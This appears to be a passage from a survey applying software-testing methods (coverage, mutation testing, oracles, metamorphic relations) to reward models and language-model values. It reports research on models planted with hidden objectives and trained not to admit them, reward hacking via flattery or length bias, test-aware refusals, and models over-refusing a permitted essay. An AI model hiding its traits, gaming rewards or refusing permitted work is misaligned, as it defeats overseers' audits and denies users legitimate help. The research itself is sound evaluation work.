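Kim and colleagues point out that thresholds avoid these problems, because a neuron covered by one test stays covered when more tests are added. So far, testers have had to choose between an arbitrary unit and a score with these problems. The reviewers think that a continuous measure, perhaps one based on the volume that the activations fill, might avoid both defects, but it could take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret.

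### Does neuron coverage find faults?

An arbitrary unit could still be useful if test sets with more coverage exposed more faults, but the early results were discouraging. In 2019 Dong and colleagues reported only a limited correlation between coverage and a network's robustness. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could make test inputs less natural and could even coincide with finding fewer faults. Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers.

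Ren and colleagues studied the same question in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two copies of each with small changes, such as a misspelling. One copy left the model's answer unchanged, while the other made it wrong. For instance, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led to an error. If coverage responds to faults, adding the texts that cause errors should raise it clearly more than adding the harmless ones.

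Texts that caused errors raised coverage only slightly more than harmless texts did. In models of the same type as Llama-2, strong neuron activation coverage rose by 22.6 percentage points with the texts that caused errors and by 21.8 with the harmless texts. Averaged over all criteria and model types, the difference was 0.32%, or 0.28% by another calculation in the same paper. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, but they were far smaller than the increase produced by new text of any kind.

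This is evidence against coverage as a way to detect errors, but the harmless texts may still have been useful as tests. Kim and colleagues altered images without changing a classifier's answers, and the altered images exposed 46 of 101 planted faults, while the originals exposed 44.

Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues tested whether it ranked their varied texts and collections made by repeatedly altering a few texts in the expected order. On classification tasks it did so in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. When they varied the balance of categories in another experiment, it did so in 30 of 33. The first figure depends on the assumption that repeated alterations add little variety. Kim and colleagues dispute this for images, because altered copies of 100 well-chosen images can produce nearly the same distribution of activations as a full test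 set.

The study also used coverage to generate tests. A program altered texts at random. When an altered text raised coverage, the program kept it to alter further. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts made the model give a wrong answer.

| Method | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Random alteration | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
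| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Combining the criteria gives a gain of 4.56 percentage points, as in the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match these results. Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight, though it amounts to finding 29% more errors. Neuron coverage alone improved the rate by only 0.15 points. The comparison gave each method the same number of texts rather than the same computing time, which favors the guided methods because they take extra time to measure coverage.

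These experiments are indirect evidence about testing a learned objective. The errors in them were mostly wrong labels after small changes to the wording, and none of the experiments tested whether coverage reveals that a model rewards the wrong thing.

### Units with a meaning

It might be more promising to measure coverage over units that people can interpret. If no test had activated a neuron that responded only to flattery, the tester would know to write one that involves flattery. Knowing that a neuron is uncovered doesn't help the tester choose the next test if nobody knows what the neuron responds to.

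Work from late 2026 challenges the standard view that most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, which would make them poor units for measuring coverage. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold for other models, a coverage report could list the concepts that the tests did and didn't activate.

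Such a list would still have missed the bonus for length. The neurons c and l in the worked example have clear meanings, and a single type A pair covers both. Counting combinations of neurons would catch the problem, but Ren and colleagues left out a criterion of this kind because the number of combinations grows so fast that checking them would take too much computation.

A list drawn from the network also omits whatever the network failed to learn. If a reward model never learned to recognize dangerous medical advice, it has no neuron for that danger to leave uncovered, so coverage can reach 100% without any test on the subject. Code coverage for ordinary programs has the same weakness. If a programmer forgot to handle negative numbers, no line of code exists for a coverage tool to flag as unused. To notice such omissions, testers need a list from a source other than the system.

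### Listing the kinds of input

One such list comes from dividing up the inputs. Testers of ordinary software form equivalence classes, groups of inputs that they expect the program to treat alike, so that one member can stand for its class. They then take at least one test from each. For a sorting program, the classes might include the empty list, lists with repeated numbers and lists already in order.

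In the worked example, if 5% of pairs are type B, with a correct short reply and an incorrect long one, then a random sample of 20 pairs has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of them, in which case the length-biased reward model ranks every pair correctly. A tester who lists the four kinds of reply and compares each correct kind with each incorrect kind needs only four pairs and always includes a type B pair. RM-Bench does the same with its three styles of reply.

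The reward model gets three of the four pairs right. The list is meant to make sure that the rare kind appears at all, so this 75% doesn't estimate the model's accuracy in use, where type B pairs may be much rarer or much more common than one in four.

Listing every combination soon becomes impossible, because each additional yes/no feature, such as whether the reply contains a table or flatters the user, doubles the number of combinations. Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every combination within each pair of features. For correctness and length, the tests must include a correct long reply, a correct short one, an incorrect long one and an incorrect short one. Each reply covers one combination for every pair, so a few well-chosen replies cover all the pairwise combinations.

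| Yes/no features | Kinds of reply | Combinations of two features | Fewest replies that cover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 760 | 8 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,740 | 8 |

The saving depends on every fault being triggered by a combination of at most two features. Suppose the features are length, formatting and flattery, and the tester uses four replies: one with none of the features, one that is long and formatted, one that is long and flattering, and one that is formatted and flattering. For any two features, these replies cover every combination of presence and absence. But if the reward model gives an undeserved bonus only to replies with all three features, none of the four will reveal it.

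A feature that nobody listed is a harder problem. If a reward model gives flattering replies higher scores, but the tester's list contains only correctness and length, the tester might write all four kinds of reply in the same neutral tone and report full coverage. The coverage figure would not show that flattery never varied, because it is a share of the listed combinations. A random sample of real replies would probably have contained some flattery. A careful tester would use both methods, because listing is better for rare cases that somebody has thought of, and random sampling is better for common cases that nobody has.

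In 2023, Dola and colleagues tried to automate the listing. As Kim and colleagues describe it, their method trains a second network to summarize inputs with a few features, then measures which combinations of those features the tests include. This score correlated strongly with the number of faults found. But a network can only pick out features that vary in its training data. If flattery is almost absent from that data, it will probably be absent from the features too.

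### Covering a written specification

The specification is another source for the list. The company in the earlier example covered 36 of its 40 principles, but it may have no test in which two of them conflict. Forty principles form 780 pairs, and a model that follows each principle when there is no conflict may still prioritize the wrong one when there is.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* tests such conflicts between values, starting from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. The researchers randomly drew 150,000 of the almost 5.5 million possible pairs, or just under 3%. For each pair, language models wrote a request that made the two values compete. In one, a user who has to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no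 caveats. The researchers also produced versions of each request in which the user leans towards one value or the other, so the test relies somewhat less on a single request to represent every way the two values can conflict.

The researchers had more than 300,000 scenarios and needed to choose which to examine. They had a language model rate, on a scale from 0 to 6, how strongly each of the twelve tested models' responses favoured or opposed each value, and looked for scenarios where the ratings were far apart. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and disagreement was widespread in more than 70,000. The filter worked well, because violations of OpenAI's specification were concentrated where the models disagreed most.

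But disagreement can't reveal a fault all the models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers judged that this broke the specification, under which no topic is off limits and models should offer perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. Because the models behaved alike, a search based on disagreement alone would have missed this case.

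The list of values records only what Claude models expressed in ordinary use, so it might omit a value that emerges only in unusual circumstances, such as when a system has control over its own training. The collection also has too few scenarios involving real biological and chemical dangers, because the models that wrote the scenarios refused many of the requests that touched on sensitive subjects.

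## Measuring tests by the planted faults they catch

Coverage shows which code the tests run, but a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault, as all four tests of the shop program did. Hossain and Dwyer (2022), in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, describe four steps between a fault and its discovery. The test has to run the faulty code, this has to put the program into a wrong internal state, the wrong state has to affect the output, and the oracle has to recognize the output as wrong. Code coverage guarantees only the first step. Mutation testing checks all four, because testers plant a fault and see whether the tests catch it.

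A copy of the program with a planted fault is a mutant, and a test set kills the mutant by exposing the fault. The degree of adequacy is

mutation score = (mutants killed) / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

where an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill it.

Suppose a tester changes the members' discount in the shop program from 10% to 20%. The test with a member who spends 100 kills this mutant, because the price comes out at 80 instead of 90. If the tester instead makes free shipping depend on the price before the discount, all four tests miss the mutant. To kill it, the tester has to add a test with a member who spends just over 50, say 53. The discount brings this member's price below the free-shipping threshold of 50, so the original program charges for shipping and the mutant doesn't. If the shop wanted free shipping to depend on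 the undiscounted price, the tester discovers that the mutant is right and the original is wrong.

### The two assumptions of 1978

The tester found the fault because the correct program happened to be one of the mutants. The inventors of mutation testing assumed that something like this holds in general. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, call it the competent programmer hypothesis: either the program is correct, or some program close to it is. They write Φ for the set of close programs. A program P passes their test with test set D if two conditions hold:

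- P gives the right answer on every test in D.
- Every program in Φ either computes the same function as P or gives a different answer from P on some test in D.

If the hypothesis is true, a program P that passes is correct. If P were incorrect, some program Q in Φ would be correct. Q would compute a different function from P, so the two would give different answers on some test in D. But both give the right answer on every test in D, so they can't differ on any of them.

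Φ is usually far too large to work through. The second assumption, the coupling effect, comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). It holds that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones. Testers who accept it need to plant only simple faults. Budd and colleagues' system for Fortran programs used 23 mutation operators, or kinds of small change, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another.

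For ordinary software, *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) cites several extensive studies that found the coupling effect, but calls the evidence for the other assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, inconclusive. The coupling effect matters a great deal because mutants are artificial. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) argues that a mutant is worth killing only if tests that kill it also tend to catch real faults.

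Equivalent mutants are the main practical problem. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by replacing its current best whenever it meets a larger number. A mutant that also replaces the current best when it meets an equal number always returns the same answer. Budd and colleagues proved that an automatic method for producing tests that satisfy their second condition would also decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no procedure can do for most programming languages of interest. A tester therefore can't assume that a surviving mutant reveals a gap in the tests, because it may be equivalent.

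*TestSuiteBench* (2026), which grades tests written by AI coding agents, avoids equivalent mutants by aiming for mutants that fail exactly one test in a reference set, since a mutant that fails a test can't be equivalent. The best of three agents killed 54% of the 12,130 mutants, and the three agents' tests combined killed 59%, so the remaining 41% are real gaps in the tests. This method may produce mutants nobody would meet in practice, such as a program that fails only on one particular text. To reduce this risk, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the mutants to change the program's logic.

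### Mutating a reward

In the worked example, c is 1 for a correct reply and l is 1 for a long one. The true reward is c, and its four mutants are l, 0.4c + 0.6l, 0.6c + 0.4l and −c. A test is a pair of replies, one correct and one incorrect, and it kills a mutant if the mutant doesn't score the correct reply higher.

| Mutant | Type A pair: correct long, incorrect short | Type B pair: correct short, incorrect long | Killed by |
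|---|---|---|---|
| l | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Type B |
| 0.4c + 0.6l | 1.0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.6 | Type B |
| 0.6c + 0.4l | 1.0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | Neither |
| −c | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Both |

The third mutant gives every correct reply at least 0.6 and every incorrect reply at most 0.4. No pair of this kind can kill it, so it is equivalent and doesn't count toward the score. A test set with any number of type A pairs kills only −c, so its mutation score is 1 out of 3. Adding one type B pair raises the score to 3 out of 3. Neuron coverage was already 100% with one type A pair.

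Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on what the developers do with the reward. Suppose a policy can write either short replies that are correct 90% of the time, with an average true reward of 0.9, or long ones that are correct 50% of the time, with an average of 0.5. The supposedly equivalent mutant averages 0.54 for the short replies and 0.70 for the long ones, so training against it favours the worse policy. Tests with pairs of replies can't detect this, because they check only the ranking and the harm comes from the size of the length bonus.

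Now suppose the real reward model has learned c + 1.5f, where f is 1 if the reply flatters the user. An incorrect reply with flattery scores 1.5 and beats a correct reply without it, which scores 1. If every reply in the test set is neutral in tone, the reward model still ranks every test pair correctly. The mutation score also stays at 3 out of 3, because none of the mutants involves flattery. Adding c + 1.5f to the mutants would lower the score to 3 out of 4 and show the tester which test to write next, but only a tester who had already thought of flattery would add it.

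### Planting faults in systems that learn

A real reward model has no readable coefficients to edit, so testers either alter the weights or structure of a finished network or plant the fault in the training process and train a new network. The second method is closer to how real faults arise, but it takes at least one training run per mutant. Training is also partly random, so two networks can behave differently without any planted fault. A test should therefore count as killing a mutant only if it detects a difference larger than chance would produce.

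In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues studied agents that learn by acting in a simulated environment and receiving rewards. Their tool, RLMutation, has 11 mutation operators based on catalogues of real bugs, including noise in the reward and a failure to record how an episode ended. They used two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and three learning algorithms. For each combination, they trained 20 agents with a given fault and 20 without.

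They compared three definitions of a kill. The simplest pairs each faulty agent with a healthy one and requires the faulty agent to earn less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward in at least 80% of the pairs. The second applies a statistical test to the rewards of the two groups. The third requires faulty agents to differ from healthy ones more than healthy ones differ among themselves. Whether a mutant was killed often depended on the definition. With one algorithm on the pole task, agents trained with noise in the reward fell below the 90% threshold in only 25% of the pairs, so the mutant survived under the simplest definition but was killed under the statistical test.

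The most important finding for learned objectives is that whether a test catches a fault can depend on the environment. Tambon and colleagues changed the masses of the cart and the pole, or the gravity and engine power for the spacecraft, until the healthy agents just began to earn noticeably different rewards. With one algorithm on the pole task, the statistical test missed four mutants in the original environment. It caught three of them in three of the four test environments each, and missed the other in all four. On the spacecraft task, it caught one mutant when gravity was lower than in the original environment but not when it was higher. The agents had learned something slightly wrong that made no measurable difference in the environment where they had trained.

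A mutation score is informative only if the mutants are neither impossible nor too easy to kill. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) collected 2,787 posts about software problems from GitHub and Stack Exchange, sorted the real faults into 48 types, derived 15 mutation operators and implemented eight of them. One of the eight cuts training short, and another changes the weight given to later rewards. To check whether their mutants could distinguish good tests from bad ones, they built a weak test set from starting positions that a healthy agent handled easily and a strong one from positions likely to cause failure. With one algorithm on the spacecraft task, the weak set scored 0.08 and the strong set 0.73 on μPRL's mutants, while both sets scored 0.83 on RLMutation's.

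μPRL replays training situations to find equivalent mutants. If a mutant performs like the original in them, the tool labels it probably equivalent and discards it. This rule is a mistake for learned objectives. If the training data in the worked example were all type A pairs, the rule would discard l and 0.4c + 0.6l, the two mutants that show whether the tests can detect a preference for length. The experiments with changed environments show that such mutants also occur in practice.

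Both tools score an agent by how much reward it earns or how often it succeeds, so they mainly detect agents that do a task badly. They would miss an agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal wherever that goal and the right one called for the same actions. The catalogue by Thomas and colleagues includes badly designed reward functions, but the tool does not yet have an operator that redesigns the reward, because each task would need its own.

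Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to agents built from language models. *AgentAssay* (2026) presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated trials on a set of scenarios show no statistically significant difference. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) ran 1,084 mutants of multi-agent systems. Of these, 1,010 were killable under a criterion based on outcomes, but only 177 under one based on safety. The same mutants can therefore produce very different scores, and a test set that reliably detects changed outcomes may have been tried on few safety faults.

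### Planted traits as mutants for tests of values

Testing the values that a trained system acts on requires a mutant whose values are wrong in a known way. Researchers make such a mutant, called a planted-behaviour model, by training a language model to have an unwanted trait. They then ask auditors who don't know the trait to find it. The audit takes the place of the test set, and its mutation score is the share of planted traits that the auditors find.

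In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game on a model to which they had given a hidden objective, exploiting its reward model. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game showed that such audits can work, but it included only one planted fault, and with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 20% to 99%. The teams also could not play again once they knew the answer.

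Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They planted 14 traits in copies of one language model. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as opposition to AI regulation, appear only when the right subject comes up. The researchers trained each trait into four models, two using documents that described the behaviour and two using sample conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained all 56 models not to admit to the trait when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses at the trait, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

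| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Altered activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies whose opening words the agent chose, produced in bulk | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of the user, produced in bulk | 53.2% |
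| Continuations of plain text outside the chat format, produced in bulk | 58.0% |

Two of the additions made the audit worse. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Agents with access to Petri's conversations relied on them too heavily and explored less for themselves.

An average over traits obscures large differences between them, just as average accuracy does for a reward model. With plain chat, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's conversations, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A company that cared mostly about deference would choose Petri, despite its lower average.

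How the researchers planted the trait made an even larger difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had learned their traits from documents, while the hardest had learned the same traits from sample conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess them. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

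These figures probably overstate how well the audits work. A run counts as a success if any one of ten guesses is right, so up to nine wrong guesses go unpenalized. The agent also starts with the information that somebody has planted a trait, and it would presumably still have produced ten guesses about a model without one. A developer who audits a new model has to decide whether there is anything to find, and a benchmark in which every model has a planted trait can't test that.

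### Planted and unplanned traits

A high detection rate is reassuring only if accidental traits are about as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the traits they planted may be easier to find, because brief training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of the network, while an unplanned trait may develop gradually and affect much more of it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays nearly the same. They planted three harmless traits in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to the military. For each trait they trained seven versions of a model by different methods, and adjusted the training so that most versions showed the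 trait about equally often. They then looked for the trait with tools that read the network's activations. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations, had an average success rate of 41.1%. Its rate was 10.8% on the versions whose trait the researchers had worked into the data for a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an unplanned trait would arise. It averaged 16.3% on a further set of models that had learned the traits from other models with planted behaviours.

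The researchers also could not rank the training methods from easy to hard, because the order changed with the trait, the tool and the underlying model. The tools did best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the planted trait, but developers auditing a new model often have no such version. The experiments planted harmless traits in models with about a billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to large models with dangerous traits. The warning about method probably does apply, since the way a trait is planted is unlikely to matter only in small models.

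These results resemble Weyuker's axiom of antiextensionality, which holds that two programs can behave identically and still need different tests. The models with planted faults behave only approximately alike, but a tool that reads activations depends on the network's internals, so its detection rate on one model may be a poor predictor of its rate on another that behaves the same way.

Planting a trait can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a planted-behaviour model should show the trait, keep the original model's abilities, and otherwise have normal-looking replies and activations. They checked 80 published models trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a measure of how natural it looked.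 Two other models followed their planted false beliefs about cakes at the same rate, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether damage to a model makes its planted trait easier to find. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool that translates activations into words revealed more of the trait in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted biases in models that answer medical questions. Models with a racial bias revealed more if they had kept more medical knowledge, whereas models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality. Other differences between the models may explain these correlations, but they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that real traits are always twice as hard to find as planted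 ones.

Planted traits are difficult to compare directly with unplanned ones, because the comparison requires unplanned traits that researchers have already found. Those traits are likely to be easier to find than the ones nobody has found yet.

### Whether the assumptions hold for objectives

For a learned objective, the training algorithm takes the programmer's place. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) compares training to a style of programming in which the tests come first and the programmer writes code until it passes them. The labelled examples are the tests, and the algorithm adjusts the network until the network fits them well enough.

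The competent programmer hypothesis looks weak in this setting. A programmer who understands the task is unlikely to write a program that sorts by colour when the job is to sort by size. A training algorithm has only the examples, and type A pairs alone can't determine whether it learns c or l. Training can bring the learned objective close to the right one on the training data, but the hypothesis requires it to be close when judged over all inputs. The hypothesis also assumes that a single right objective exists, which is doubtful where a company's principles contradict each other.

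The coupling effect is harder to judge. Budd and colleagues proved a version of it for decision tables, which are lists of rules such as "if the customer is a member and the order is large, ship free". Each mutant changes one "doesn't matter" in a rule to a yes or a no. They showed that if a set of tests uses every rule and kills all these mutants, it also distinguishes the table from every inequivalent table with the same conditions and actions, however different its rules. But the proof assumes that each rule leads to a different set of actions, so you can tell from the output which rule produced it. Without this assumption the result can fail. In their example, eight tests kill every mutant of one table but can't distinguish it from a second table that gives a different answer on another input.

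Tests of values rarely satisfy that assumption. A model that refuses to help with a break-in may do so out of concern for the victim, because it has learned to avoid certain words, or because it has noticed that it is being tested. The refusal looks the same in each case. A test that catches a simple mutant, such as a model that always helps with break-ins, may not catch a model that refuses for the wrong reason.

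Experiments give mixed evidence for the coupling effect. Tambon and colleagues combined pairs of planted faults, and many of the combinations were harder to detect than the individual faults (6 of 12 under one definition of a kill and 16 of 23 under another). Yet for each of these harder combinations, at least one environment that exposed a single fault also exposed the pair, which is consistent with the coupling effect. In AuditBench, however, tools that worked well on one group of models gave almost no help on another group with the same traits, even though the faults were no more complex and differed only in how they were planted.

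If neither assumption is secure, a low mutation score is more informative than a high one. When an auditor has ten guesses and knows there is a planted trait to find, but finds it in only 35.5% of runs, the audit is a poor basis for concluding that a new model has no unwanted traits. Even an audit that found every planted trait would support a claim only about traits of those kinds, planted in those ways.

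The list of mutants can improve over time. Budd and colleagues ran "beat the system" experiments, in which a highly skilled person tried to get errors past their mutation system. They cared less about how many errors got through than about which kinds, because a kind that got through repeatedly pointed to a missing mutation operator. Developers of reward models could do the same by asking people to build a reward model with a serious fault that passes all the existing tests. They could also add a mutant for every fault that users discover after release, such as the reward for flattery, so that the next test set has to catch it.

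## The oracle problem in judging values

A test kills a mutant only if an oracle identifies the mutant's behaviour as wrong. In AuditBench this was fairly easy, because the researchers had planted the traits and could compare the agent's guesses with a known answer. A tester checking whether a new reward model scored a reply correctly, or whether a policy acted well, has no known answer to compare against.

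Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty for ordinary software in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). Testing theorists had assumed that testers can tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if applying one would take an impractical amount of effort. Programs written to compute an unknown answer are typical examples.

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), sort oracles into four kinds.

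| Kind | Source of the verdict | Ordinary program | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of right behaviour | "Ascending order, no number lost" | A program that checks a task's required result |
| Derived | Other evidence, such as an earlier version or a second run | Last year's release | A rule linking the scores of two replies |
| Implicit | Signs of trouble in almost any program | A crash | An empty or garbled reply |
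| Human | A person's judgment, where nobody can automate it | An accountant reading an invoice | An annotator choosing between replies |

A real oracle can be compared with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* has plainer names for the errors that unsound and incomplete oracles make: a miss is a wrong result that passes, and a false alarm is a right result that fails. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from scientific software. A check that an output file has the right structure can accept a file full of meaningless constants, which is a miss. A byte-for-byte comparison with a reference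 file can reject a correct result that another program wrote in a slightly different format, which is a false alarm.

### Why values are a hard case

Developers train a reward model because they could not write down a specification, so testers have none to check the model against. They usually rely on the same kind of human choices that supplied the training data. If annotators favoured long replies in both sets, the model will learn that bias and the test will not reveal it.

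People also disagree, and not always because one of them is mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because a detailed answer can please one user and seem too wordy to another. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should act on a preference it remembers, two annotators judged 400 situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the remembered preference applied to the request, but when each picked out all the acceptable replies, they chose exactly the same set in only 62.0% of situations. Exact agreement on a set is a strict standard, since one borderline reply is enough to break it, but the results still show that two people can agree almost perfectly about which principle applies and disagree about what it requires.

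Individuals are not consistent with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between replies after three days, and preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the close calls that a reward model also has to make in use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts in two public datasets, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical annotator was routinely inconsistent, so the problem was not limited to a few careless people.

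### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a reward model ranks a share *a* of test pairs correctly, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a reward model is right 95% of the time and the test labels are wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and two wrong answers always match, the model will agree with the labels 90.5% of the time (90.25% when both are right, plus 0.25% when both are wrong). A perfect reward model would score 95% on the same test.

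| Reward model's true accuracy | Measured, 5% of labels wrong | Measured, 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 74% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 80% |

The last column is plausible. If people have fixed preferences but report the wrong one 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, they give the same answer twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, which is the figure from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Labels that noisy shrink the measured gap between a 90% accurate reward model and a perfect one from ten points to six.

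A tester who knows *e* can correct for this effect using a = (measured − e) / (1 − 2e). The correction assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the label errors, which they probably aren't. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and reward models may well make more errors on these prompts too.

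In the worked example, the test set has 95 type A pairs, where the correct reply is the long one, and 5 type B pairs, where it is the short one. If the annotators share the learned reward's bias towards length and mislabel all five type B pairs, only 5% of the labels are wrong. The learned reward, 0.4c + 0.6l, is right on 95% of pairs, but it agrees with every label, so it scores 100%. The true reward scores 95% because it disagrees with the five wrong labels. A developer who chose between them by test score would choose the biased one.

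Accuracy can also hide noise in the training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected replies in some of the pairs. Swapping 16.3% of the pairs was enough to halve the average gap between the scores that the smaller of two models gave the two replies, but with 30% swapped, that model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information, yet the scores were still ordered by length.

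### Language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the oracle. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) compared five such judges with human labels, each on the quality it was meant to score. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.55 for coherence and 0.33 for fluency. Given one summary that was faithful to its source and one that wasn't, the faithfulness judge scored the faithful one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the human labels may explain part of the shortfall, but these figures don't show how much.

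### Testing relations between answers

Some tests can find a fault without anyone knowing whether a particular output is correct. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 0.7, so a program that returns two different numbers has a fault. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends these relations for software built on language models, where there are rarely enough labelled answers.

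Two relations for a reward model show the main varieties. One requires the ranking of two replies to stay the same when the tester changes the wording or layout of both in the same way without changing their meaning:

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) exactly when r(x′, y₁′) > r(x′, y₂′)

where x′, y₁′ and y₂′ are the altered prompt and replies. Suppose the prompt asks for two species that live in the ocean, one reply names two, and the other names three. If the ranking flips when the tester puts a space before every full stop and comma, at least one of the two rankings is wrong. The tester knows this without having decided which reply is better.

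The other relation requires the score to fall when the tester adds an error to a correct reply and changes nothing else. In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model's score fell by only 0.01.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes that should preserve the ranking to an existing benchmark, and tested ten leading reward models. In every mathematics pair of the original benchmark, the correct solution had its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced ranking accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%, so a good part of the original score had come from recognising the box. Of the seven reward models that output a numerical score, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

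Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a reply and its paraphrase. Its accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell by 8.7 points when the pairs were altered, compared with 16.6 points for a model trained in the standard way. The benefit extended to kinds of change that were absent from its training. However, its accuracy on the unaltered pairs was lower, at 66.4% instead of 70.6%.

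A single reversed ranking may be an accident, so *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests to find systematic weaknesses. It applies ten kinds of change, five to prompts (such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link) and five to replies (such as synonyms, greater length or translation). For each pair of replies, it calculates the Bradley–Terry probability that the better one wins, before and after the change. If a change has no systematic effect, this probability is equally likely to rise or fall. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result shows a fall at least as large as the one in the real data.

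Testing 26 reward models against ten changes takes 260 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would indicate a weakness by chance even if none existed. Zang and colleagues adjusted the threshold to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses they report. On chat data, their table shows at least one weakness in 22 of the 26 models (the text gives 80.7%, which would be 21). Translating the replies significantly lowered confidence in all 22, while putting quotation marks around the prompt did so in only two.

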